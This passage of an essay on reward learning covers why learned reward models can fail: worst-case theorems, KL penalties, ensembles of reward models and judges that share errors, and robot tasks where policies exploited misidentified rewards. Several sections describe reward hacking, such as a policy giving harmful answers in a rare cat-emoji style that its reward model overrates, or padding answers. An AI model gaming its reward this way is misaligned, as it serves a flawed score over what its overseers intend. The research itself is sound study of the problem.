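Here γ is the discount rate and min D is the probability of the rarest case. Because of discounting, the range of J is at most the range of r divided by 1 − γ, so the product of the terms before min D is at most 1/√2, or about 0.71. With that most favourable value, a rarest case with a probability of one in a million, and a tolerated regret of 0.1, the error must be below 0.71 × 0.000001 × 0.1, or about 7 in 100 million of the reward range.

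A rough check with one prompt and one misjudged response gives nearly the same number. For a response with a regret of 0.1 to look best, r̂ must overrate it, underrate the truly best response, or do both, by a total of at least a tenth of the range. If the misjudged response turns up once in a million draws, an error of a tenth adds only 1 in 10 million to the average error. So the bound can't be much stricter than necessary, and Fluri and colleagues prove that it is tight up to the factor √2.

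One in a million is also a high probability for a text response. If the language model gives every word a probability of one half, a 20-word response has a probability of about one in a million, and a 100-word response has a probability below one in 10^30. An error below 7 in 100 million is hardly easier to verify than to achieve. To be 99 per cent confident of it, even someone who could look up the intended reward would have to check about 65 million random cases and find r̂ exactly right on all of them.

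### Bad policies that the data rarely cover

In practice developers accept some error and stop. So fix ε and L in advance, and suppose that some policy has a regret of at least L while D gives its outputs a total probability below ε. Fluri and colleagues prove that D is then unsafe, by building a reward function that fails:

r̂(x, y) = r(x, y) if the bad policy never produces (x, y), and slightly more than the maximum of r otherwise.

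On the bad policy's outputs, the error in r̂ is at most slightly more than the full range of the true reward. Those outputs make up less than ε of the data, so the average error can stay within ε. But they now have the highest scores under r̂, so the bad policy is optimal for r̂.

This r̂ is a gated rival whose gate covers the outputs of one bad policy. If D never produces those outputs, r̂ fits every labelled comparison exactly as well as r does. If D occasionally produces them, r̂ fits slightly worse, by an amount the developers have already decided to tolerate.

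Fluri and colleagues illustrate the construction with a chatbot that should refuse requests such as how to build a bomb. Its reward model learns from examples that penalize harmful answers and reward refusals. But harmful answers can come in many styles, including different languages, and some styles will be very rare in the data, such as putting a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model could score harmful answers in that style highly with almost no increase in training error, and a policy optimized against it could learn to give them.

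Adding cat-emoji answers to the data fixes this gap, but there may be too many gaps to fix. If there are at least 1/ε policies, each with a regret of at least L, and no two share an output, then no data distribution is safe. At an allowed error of 0.01, a hundred such policies are enough. Their outputs don't overlap, so the probabilities of their outputs under D sum to at most 1, and at least one policy's outputs have a total probability of 0.01 or less. An r̂ can give those outputs the top score and stay within the allowed error. Shifting the data towards them leaves a smaller share for the other policies' outputs.

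Collecting more data of every kind can lower ε, and the argument then needs more policies. At an error of 0.0001 it needs 10,000, which are not hard to find, since fourteen independent yes-or-no choices of style give 16,384 combinations. The regret condition is harder to meet because each policy must do badly overall. A chatbot that misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand doesn't count unless those prompts weigh heavily in the intended reward.

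Fluri and colleagues show that, at least for training without a penalty, a distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies a certain list of linear inequalities. The coefficients depend on the intended reward, which is what the designers were trying to learn, so the test works only in toy environments.

### From a possible failure to a probable one

All the negative results are about the worst case. They prove that a bad r̂ exists, but not that any training procedure would find it. Training may be as unlikely to produce a reward that matches r everywhere except on cat-emoji answers as it is to produce a rule that flips its sign at 2,000 words.

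Fluri and colleagues treat reward learning and policy optimization as black boxes, which they believe is "the only assumption that we can tractably make". They expect deep learning to do better than the worst case here, as it does elsewhere, and they leave open how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause. They also suggest that the biases of ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback don't remove the problem, because they prove a version of the result for it. This claim is too strong, because that version uses the real procedure's loss and KL penalty but still covers every reward function that fits, including those that no network would ever learn.

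To turn the possibility into a probability, one would need to know how likely training is to produce each reward function that fits:

expected regret = Σ P(r̂ | data, training procedure) · Reg(policy trained on r̂).

The sum runs over all reward functions. The theorems show that some of its terms have high regret. The learner's inductive bias, rather than the loss, determines the weights.

Knowing the average chance of error wouldn't be enough, because a policy can exploit a single kind of output that the reward model overrates. Suppose there are 300 rare styles, and the trained reward model has a 1 per cent chance of badly overrating each one, independently of the others. The chance that it badly overrates at least one is 95 per cent. If the chance per style is one in 100,000, the chance of at least one such error is 0.3 per cent. So one would need to know how often reward models badly overrate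 rare outputs, and whether those errors are independent or tend to occur together.

The policy also has to find the overrated output. Fluri and colleagues assume that it ends up optimal for r̂, but a real policy learns mainly from responses it already tends to write. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can protect it. The paper compares training on the true reward with training on one that is wrong only on a set of outputs the initial policy rarely produces. The two policies stay close for a given length of training if the set's initial probability is below a threshold, but that threshold shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and output features have length at most 1. Keeping the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of outputs within 0.01 of each other then requires an initial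 probability below about 5 in 10 million for one unit of training time, and below 2 in 100 billion for two. The proof also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a language model. It is a good reason to doubt that policies often reach the worst case, but it can't rule that out after long training.

No-free-lunch theorems have a similar gap between what is possible and what is likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with eight kinds of oatmeal, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. Someone who has tasted six kinds must guess whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible answers, and any guess gets both kinds right in one case, one kind right in two cases, and neither right in the fourth. If the four answers are equally probable, every learner averages 50 per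 cent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no justification for assuming equal probability, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They keep a weaker result, that any learner that uses only data does badly in some situation where another learner does well.

Fluri and colleagues hold the intended reward fixed and vary the reward that training might find, while the no-free-lunch theorems hold the learner fixed and vary the truth. In Goodman's terms, the first worry is that the learner concludes emeralds are grue when they are green, and the second is that the learner always concludes they are green, even when they are grue. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a learner's performance as an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry for every possible truth. Roughly, performance depends on how well the learner's guesses match the truths that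 are actually probable.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data are far more regular than they would be if every possible truth were equally likely, and that neural networks are biased toward this regularity. This is a good reply to the claim that all learners are equal. But they distinguish it from how well a model performs on test cases from a different source, which is what matters for an optimized policy.

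### What a KL penalty changes

Developers hope that the KL penalty will keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. Fluri and colleagues find some support for this. The penalized policy has lower regret than the reference policy if D covers every case, the reference policy isn't already optimal for the penalized intended reward, and the error is small enough. The difficulty is again how small the error must be. If for every prompt there is some bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give, then comparisons sampled from that policy are unsafe even with the penalty.

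The penalty grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity. Suppose a bad response has a reference probability of one in a million, all others score 0, and β is 0.1. The bad response makes up half of the optimal policy's output once its score reaches 0.1 × ln 1,000,000, or 1.38 points. Raters who compare pairs sampled from the reference policy see it in about two pairs in a million, so its wrong score changes the average predicted choice probability by at most two millionths. A response a thousand times rarer needs only 0.69 points more to reach the same share of the output, and its effect on the training error is a thousand times smaller.

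A cap on scores makes the penalty more useful. If no two scores differ by more than one point, then at β = 0.1 the penalized policy can multiply a response's odds by at most about 22,000. That would raise the one-in-a-million response to about 2 per cent. But ten thousand such responses, with a combined reference probability of 1 per cent, could together rise to over 99 per cent.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak. They replace it with one based on the χ²-divergence, which grows with the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. For a policy that always gives a response with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy, the logarithm is about 14 and the ratio is a million. With this penalty, the amount of data needed to compete with another policy depends on how well the data cover that policy,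 not on how well they cover every policy the optimizer might try. The trained policy should therefore compete with the best well-covered policy and never be much worse than the reference. This doesn't contradict Fluri and colleagues, who require low regret against the best policy overall, whether or not the data cover it.

The damage a KL-penalized policy can do also depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as true value plus error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values aren't very rare, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, while being no better than it. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the policy arbitrarily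 good. The two open reward models they tested, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, looked light-tailed, but the second result also requires independence, which Kwa and colleagues doubt holds in practice. A gated rival violates independence by design, since its errors fall on bad outputs.

Later experiments with KL penalties have been less encouraging. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to maximize another language model's scores, both without a KL penalty and with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, reward hacking (high scores for poor outputs) was similar at every weight.

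A penalty can also do harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied policies rewarded by an automatic check that accepts some wrong answers. In one setting, raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 0.98 to 0.82, because the penalty kept the policy's mix of right and wrong accepted answers close to the reference's when training would otherwise have improved it.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a general limit for such checks. Two accounts of which accepted answers are correct can be exact opposites and still fit the same training record, so any adjustment that suppresses wrong answers under one account suppresses right answers under the other. A KL penalty uses only the policy and the check, so it can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Someone has to find out which answers are correct, and Moya and colleagues do this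 by auditing individual answers.

### What held-out accuracy can show

Suppose a finished reward model picks the wrong response in 25 per cent of 10,000 new comparisons. A standard bound, a special case of one that Goldblum and colleagues use, gives 99 per cent confidence that its true error rate is at most 26.5 per cent. The bound holds for any network and any inductive bias, but it assumes that future comparisons come from the same source as the test comparisons. Optimizing a policy against the reward model breaks this assumption, because the policy's outputs then depend on the reward model's scores.

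*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, attributes the problem to the error on the response the optimizer chooses. Suppose r̂ scores 99 equally good responses correctly but rates one bad response 5 points too high, giving it the top score. The average error over the 100 responses is 0.05 points, but a policy that picks the top-scoring response gets the 5-point error every time.

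Zhao presents a bound on a model's error on a new data source. The bound depends on the model's error on the old source, the discrepancy between the two sources, and how well any single model can do on both. If the network can express the intended reward, the last term is no obstacle, because the intended reward is right everywhere. But *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes an impossibility result in which the learner's error can exceed one half with probability greater than one half, even though one model does well on both sources and the correct labels follow the same rule on both. Only a small discrepancy between the sources rules this out, and a hard-optimized policy makes the discrepancy large.

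How much this matters depends on how developers use the reward model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and reward models of similar accuracy led to policies of different quality. One likely reason, given in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed set of responses, while reinforcement learning applies the reward model to whatever the current policy generates.

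*RewardBench 2* (2025), a newer benchmark, did much better for best-of-n selection. Its accuracy scores strongly predicted results across 113 reward models. That makes sense, because best-of-n with a moderate n chooses among responses that an unchanged policy already writes. For reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family.

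Shang and colleagues then trained four small language models against 13 reward models each and measured the improvement with a separate reward model, which they treated as the true reward. They tested how well ordinary accuracy predicted the improvement, and did the same for versions of accuracy that ignore mistakes unlikely to affect training. The adjusted versions usually predicted it better, but every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative. A developer who trains with the most accurate of several reward models may therefore get a worse policy than another would have produced.

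## Reward models trained on the same data that disagree on new outputs

Researchers can test directly which reward models training produces by repeating the same training many times, changing only the random choices, and comparing the results. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google did this in a paper first posted in December 2023. Their models are small and old by today's standards, but the experiment is still the most complete of its kind.

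### Twenty-five reward models per task

The group pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The group then fine-tuned each copy five times per task with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

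In TL;DR, human raters compared summaries of Reddit posts, and in Helpfulness they compared an assistant's replies. The third task, XSum/NLI, rewards news summaries that are consistent with the article, and its reward models learned from labels on single examples rather than comparisons.

The 25 models did almost equally well on held-out data. Average accuracy on XSum/NLI was 86.7, 88.3 and 91.3 per cent for the three sizes, with standard deviations of 0.9, 1.2 and 0.5 points. The table gives the corresponding figures for the other two tasks, and how often two reward models picked the same output from 16 new ones.

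| Task and size | Held-out accuracy, % | Same pick, shared pretraining | Same pick, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 70% | 45% |
| TL;DR, large | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 65% | 39% |
| TL;DR, XL | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 57% | 40% |
| Helpfulness, base | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 62% | 41% |
| Helpfulness, large | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 58% | 41% |
| Helpfulness, XL | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 55% | 44% |

Two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different outputs more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. They still agreed much more often than random picks would, which is 6 per cent of the time. The pretraining seed made a large difference even though pretraining involves no human comparisons.

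Different picks may be harmless if several of the 16 outputs are about equally good. *RewardBench 2* found a close link between accuracy and best-of-n results (a correlation of 0.87), so two equally accurate models could well pick different outputs of similar quality. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also checked how other reward models scored each winner. On TL;DR at XL size, the reward model that picked the winner among 64 summaries scored it 2.21 points above an average summary. The gain was 89 per cent as large when measured by reward models from the same pretraining run, and 76 per cent as large when measured by those from other runs. Some shortfall is inevitable, since selection favours outputs that the model doing the picking overrates. The further drop for other pretraining runs is the effect of the pretraining seed. Scale didn't remove this effect, as models from other runs measured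 80 per cent of the gain at base size and 74 per cent at large.

Reinforcement learning made the disagreement worse. During training on TL;DR, the group regularly sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, especially under a weak KL penalty, and it was lower for pairs from different pretraining runs than for pairs that shared one.

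The paper describes the models as agreeing in-distribution, but their similar accuracy is limited evidence of this, since two models that are each right on 71.4 per cent of comparisons could disagree on as many as 57 per cent of them. The XL models also hadn't learned everything they could from the labels. A single larger T5 reached 79.5 per cent on TL;DR, so part of the disagreement is probably ordinary error that a better learner would remove. The falling rank correlation is better evidence for a grue-like problem, because it compares the same reward models before and after the policy changes.

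### What averaging can repair

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models, either from five pretraining runs or from five fine-tuning runs on one pretrained model. They measured win rate as the share of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model scored the selected output above one from the unoptimized policy.

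| XL reward models | TL;DR, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble across pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Ensemble across fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |

Both ensembles here use the mean score. More cautious rules, such as taking the lowest score or subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, generally did no better.

The pretraining ensemble helped more when a weaker KL penalty let the policy move further from its starting point. With base-size reward models on Helpfulness, halving the penalty weight from 0.05 to 0.025 cut the policy's score from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with the fine-tuning ensemble, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with the pretraining ensemble.

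The larger T5 was trained on the same comparisons, so it may share the smaller models' mistakes. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those comparisons, to judge the outputs of the XL-based policies. Ensembles still beat single models. On Helpfulness, though, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly in best-of-32 selection, and PaLM 2's judgments showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the T5 scores had.

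*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a proof of why averaging reward models from different training runs reduces reward hacking, and derives the rate. But averaging can only cancel errors that vary between runs.

### Errors that the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which optimized outputs had drifted far from the labelled data, and found several that the ensembles did nothing to stop:

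- On Helpfulness, about 8 per cent of the labelled replies were lists. After reinforcement learning the figure was roughly 50 per cent for three of the five members, and for the ensemble too.
- On TL;DR, the ensemble's policy wrote summaries twice as long as before. The longest passage copied from the post also doubled.
- On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary that leaves out the numbers can't get them wrong.

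These errors don't all have the same source. In the TL;DR data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and the reward models extended this pattern far beyond the range where raters had shown it. Lists, however, were about equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so the comparisons showed no overall preference for them. Something else the training runs had in common must have favoured lists, or some feature that tends to come with them.

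A cautious averaging rule doesn't help with length. Suppose five reward models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra sentence. The standard deviation of their scores then rises by 0.14 points per sentence, but the mean rises by a full point. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean still leaves a gain of 0.86 points per sentence, so the longest summary available gets the highest score. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data. In their account, optimization can push the policy toward outputs where every model extrapolates in the same wrong way.

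### Underspecification

Disagreement between reward models is one case of a wider problem called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022), first posted in 2020 by a large Google team, described the problem as common in modern machine learning. Models that differed only in their random seeds did about equally well in-domain but varied widely off-distribution. Teney and colleagues, who later formalized underspecification, say the prevalence of this effect was surprising. Three members of the Google team later worked on the reward model experiment.

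D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between the training problem and the intended use. If a shortcut fits the training data better than the intended rule, every competent training run will learn the shortcut. In an underspecified pipeline, the two fit equally well, and small random choices can determine which one a run learns. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a summary for general readers, notes that behaviour can vary between training runs even after developers have dealt with the familiar structural problems.

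The list-format answers don't fit either category well. The data seem neither to have favored lists nor to have penalized them, which suggests underspecification, yet most of the runs agreed. A developer who measured ambiguity by the spread between seeds would have underestimated it. Changing the seed only samples the rules that one training procedure tends to reach, and many other rules may fit the comparisons equally well. Teney and colleagues found that different starting weights don't always produce significantly different models, so their method adds a loss term that makes the models differ.

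### How much agreement is worth

When reward models that fit the training comparisons equally well disagree about a new output, the comparisons and the training procedure together don't determine its score. Agreement is harder to interpret, because it may come from something the models share other than the comparisons. English speakers all predict that the next emerald will be green because they learned the same colour words, not because the emeralds examined so far rule out grue.

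Suppose five reward models all prefer lists. If the data settled the question, they were certain to agree. If the data left it open and each run was equally likely to go either way, they would all agree one time in 16, so their agreement multiplies the odds that the data settled the question by 16. But if a shared bias gives each run a 95 per cent chance of preferring lists, they would all agree 77 per cent of the time even if the data left the question open, so their agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

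Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that we can't distinguish true quality from an error shared by every judge using the scores alone. They write each judge's score as the response's true quality, plus an offset for the prompt, plus an error that depends on the response. Adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. If five judges each give a list 3 points and a paragraph 1 point, the list may be 2 points better, or the two may be equally good and every judge may overrate lists by 2 points. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence of quality or a further assumption about the errors.

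Disagreement can even be a good sign. If each judge's error is the sum of a part that all J judges share, with variance C, and an independent part with variance U, the average score has an error variance of C + U/J and the expected disagreement is U(J − 1)/J. For five judges with C = 1 and U = 0.1, the disagreement is 0.08 and the error variance of the average is 1.02. With C = 0 and U = 1, the disagreement rises to 0.8, but the error variance falls to 0.2.

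The same algebra gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Afrin and Shihab found that panels of four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56, and at that correlation no number of extra models would be worth more than 1.8. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because they measured errors against another reward model, whose own noise looks exactly like an error that the whole panel shares.

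Averaging still helped in their tests. On school mathematics problems with known answers, five models together picked a correct solution from 32 candidates 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average. None of the more elaborate ways of weighting the five did reliably better than a plain mean.

Language models prompted to act as judges have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, or odds of 10 to 1, compared with about 10,000 to 1 for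 independent judges of the same quality. On pairs of responses from RewardBench, a task much closer to reward modeling, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result on legal questions. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

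### Newer reward models and judges

Nobody seems to have repeated the pretraining half of the 2023 experiment on a current model, probably because it requires several complete pretraining runs. The closest later work on seeds is *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), which studied ten reward models trained on the same set of roughly 50,000 comparisons. The models' scores for the same response typically had a variance above 3. The gap in score between a preferred and a rejected response also varied substantially, so the models differed by more than an added constant.

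Banerjee and colleagues call these models independently trained, but the models differ only in their final layer. They fine-tuned one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, froze it, and trained ten final layers on top for half a pass through the data. Each layer is a linear function of the same 2,048 features, which makes the Bradley–Terry loss convex, so different runs cannot get stuck in separate local minima. Longer training would tend to make the ten layers converge wherever the comparisons constrain them, so some of the reported disagreement may come from stopping early. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which trains a similar set of small networks on a frozen model, adds a term that keeps each network near its random starting point to stop them from converging on a single solution.

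Banerjee and colleagues use the variance to make the policy cautious about uncertain scores. In a simulated choice among three responses, this cut the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39 per cent to 0.15 per cent. However, they assume that each score is centred on the true reward, which rules out a bias shared by the reward models.

Many developers now replace the trained reward model with a language model that grades each response, often against a rubric, a written list of criteria for that prompt. Researchers have mostly varied the judge rather than the random seed, so their results are only indirect evidence about how reward models trained on the same data disagree. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with the same rubrics and five different judges. The model's score on HealthBench,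 a medical benchmark, rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five scores was about half the largest improvement.

The judges also shared an error, a preference for longer answers. The model's answers averaged 1,610 characters before training, and between 3,016 and 4,742 after training under each of the four judges for which Liu and colleagues report lengths. Averaging two judges' scores gave a policy that scored 0.307, between the results for the two judges alone. Ignoring the roughly 5 per cent of responses on which the two disagreed most raised this to 0.347, slightly better than any single judge, so disagreement helped to identify unreliable rewards. It can't, however, identify a preference for length that both judges have. An explicit length penalty brought the answers back to 1,815 characters under one judge with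 no loss of score, but the researchers could choose that penalty only because they already knew what the shared error was.

Eisenstein and colleagues saw an advantage of shared origin between reward models from one pretraining run, and it also appears between judges from one model family. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a policy against rubrics, then graded it on how much its answers covered and on criteria written by physicians. The policy gained 17.7 points in coverage and lost 8.2 on the physicians' criteria when the judge came from the same family as the one used in training. It gained only 5.5 and lost 28.1 when the judge was an outside model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

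Using judges from several families doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a January 2026 paper on training without ground-truth labels, averaged the verdicts of four small models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The policy still collapsed into reward hacking late in training, as it had with a single evaluator.

A rubric can cause the judges who use it to make the same error. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), majority verdicts reached with and without the rubric agreed in only 27.8 per cent of 432 comparisons between a trained policy and its starting point. In 70.4 per cent, the verdict with the rubric favoured the trained policy and the verdict without it favoured the starting point. Adding more judges who read the same rubric would not have exposed this conflict.

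Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, found that the measured rate of reward hacking depends on the model configuration used to check for it. They kept 45 rubrics, the responses designed to exploit them and the judge's scores fixed, and changed only the configuration that decided whether each exploit had succeeded. The measured success rate was 33.3 per cent with one configuration, 75.6 with another and 66.7 with a third. The other two configurations also flagged all 15 exploits that the first one flagged, but Qin and colleagues don't treat this agreement as independent evidence, because all three relied on the same supporting certificates.

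## Which regularities reward models extend to new cases

Whole ensembles of reward models shared the errors of overrating long summaries and overrating lists. Length and list format are familiar features of text that can be defined without a date or an "or". Studies of wrong generalizations in many other reward models show how typical these two errors are. The first systematic study used simulated robots, where the intended reward is a known formula.

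### Three robot tasks

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three robot tasks: moving an arm's tip to a target (Reacher), bringing a spoonful of food to a person's mouth (Feeding), and scratching a spot on a person's arm (Itch Scratching). They generated behaviour of varied quality by replacing some of an expert policy's actions with random ones. They used each task's true reward to label comparisons and grade the final policies, but the reward models learned only from the comparisons.

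Each reward model was a small network with two hidden layers, trained on 52,326 comparisons. That is exactly the number of possible pairs among 324 runs, so the data probably reused a few hundred runs across many comparisons. The group then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on test comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
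| Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Success rate, policy trained on true reward | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Learned reward of the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward of the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| True reward of the first policy | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True reward of the second policy | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |

In the learned-reward rows, the bad policy scored higher than the good one on all three tasks, and more than twice as high on Feeding. If reinforcement learning had merely failed to find good behaviour, the good policy would have scored higher, so reinforcement learning didn't cause the problem.

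In Reacher, the bad policy folded the arm and spun it as fast as possible. The reward model had correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target. But the high-reward states in the training data also had slightly higher joint speeds, so the model had learned to add a little reward for speed. Spinning produced speeds far beyond any in the data, and the small bonus grew with them. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, the policy improved drastically.

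Test accuracy did not predict any of this. When the group added noise to the labels, some reward models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy led to worse policies than others that had trained on less data and reached 98.5 per cent.

### The spoon behind the head

The Feeding error is the clearest known example of a grue-like reward hypothesis that a network learned. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, negative if the spoon is behind it. Apart from the terms for the food itself, the intended reward rises as |d| falls, but the reward model learned a reward that rises as d falls, even below zero.

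| Position of the spoon | Intended score, −\|d\| | Learned score, −d |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | +20 |

In most runs the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and in few if any did it go behind the head, so the two rules agreed on nearly all the data. A policy trained on the learned rule moves the spoon towards the mouth and then keeps going, because the back of the head scores higher than the mouth.

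In terms of distance, |d|, the learned rule is gated, giving −|d| in front of the mouth and |d| behind it. But the network received the signed difference, d, as an input. In terms of d, the learned rule is simply −d, and the intended rule is gated, giving −d in front and d behind. A network can compute −d with a single weight but needs at least two hidden units to compute |d|. Goodman described the same symmetry between green and grue, and here the intended reward plays the role of grue.

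Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help here, because the misused input is one that the true reward depends on.

The intended rule in Itch Scratching also has conditions. The tool must touch the right spot, must have moved far enough since the last contact, and must not press too hard. Tien and colleagues tried more data, a larger network, perfect labels and only relevant inputs, but still didn't get a policy that scratched. Performance rose sharply once they added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred. They suspect that the network learns correlations between a few variables that hold throughout a run, and so misses a rule whose variables matter only in certain contexts. However, these networks started from random weights, while a language model has already learned far more concepts before it is trained on comparisons.

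### Sixty-nine shifts for a language model

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, ran a much broader test on reward models built from LLaMA, Meta's language model. They assembled 69 distribution shifts in eight categories, each pairing a source dataset for training with a target dataset for testing. The datasets contain instructions, each with a better and a worse response. ChatGPT generated 24 of the datasets entirely, 11 came from earlier work, and the remaining 33 combined earlier data with ChatGPT's text, usually using ChatGPT for the worse responses.

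In six of the categories, the target differs greatly from the source in skill, difficulty, response quality, context, language or encoding, or the task's resemblance to ordinary internet text. The other two, unwanted personas and spurious cues, test for particular mistakes.

Accuracy on the target dataset is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher. Accuracy might be low only because the base model lacks knowledge of the subject, so Clymer and colleagues estimated a ceiling by training on up to 650 examples from the target dataset, or a substitute for it, with misleading cues removed. They call accuracy divided by this ceiling "elicitation".

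The 30-billion-parameter model did well on the distant targets. After training on Python problems alone, it reached 87 per cent elicitation on questions about US history and 96 per cent on problems in an altered version of Python. It would be natural to conclude that it had learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction. The probes suggest otherwise:

| Training data | Target | Accuracy | Ceiling |
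|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles in text form | Trick questions that people often get wrong | 13% | 100% |
| Python problems | Instructions that ask for a wrong answer | 42% | 95% |
| Mathematics | Instructions that come with a bribe to disobey | 46% | 92% |
| Visual puzzles in text form | Questions where the wrong response mimics the user's opinion or error | 94% | 97% |

In the third row, for example, a prompt forbids capital letters but mentions that the responder would get $100 for using them. Random choice would be right half the time. The probe in the last row did not find a failure.

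Clymer and colleagues concluded that the reward models favour personas that resemble internet text over responses that follow the instruction. Their main evidence is a comparison with a rule that ignores the training data and picks the response to which the base model assigns higher probability. The trained reward model agreed with this rule on 70 per cent of target pairs, but picked the better response on only 66 per cent.

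The more probable response was usually the better one in the source data too, so likelihood could have been a misleading cue there. But how well the cue worked in a source dataset correlated only weakly (0.2) with how much the two sets of mistakes overlapped on the target. "Persona" is therefore a fairly loose interpretation of a pattern of mistakes.

### How much the intended features count

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared how much weight reward models give to intended and unintended features. The study used Anthropic's public set of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and two versions of a 435-million-parameter reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one trained without this dataset and one with it. GPT-4 Turbo marked every response for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points each feature adds to the score when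 the others stay the same.

The reward for harmlessness rose from −0.85 points before training on the dataset to 2.09 points after it. The reward for eloquence, which was unintended, fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. After training, a harmless response without eloquence therefore scores 1.28 points higher than a harmful, eloquent one, other features being equal. The comparisons taught the model to reward harmlessness, as intended, and the remaining eloquence bonus came from earlier training.

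The later model still scored the rejected response higher in 26 per cent of the pairs, and in 8 per cent of all pairs it reversed the earlier model's correct ranking. Much of this disagreement is probably label noise. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86 per cent of the pairs that both models ranked correctly, but on only 34 per cent of those that both got wrong.

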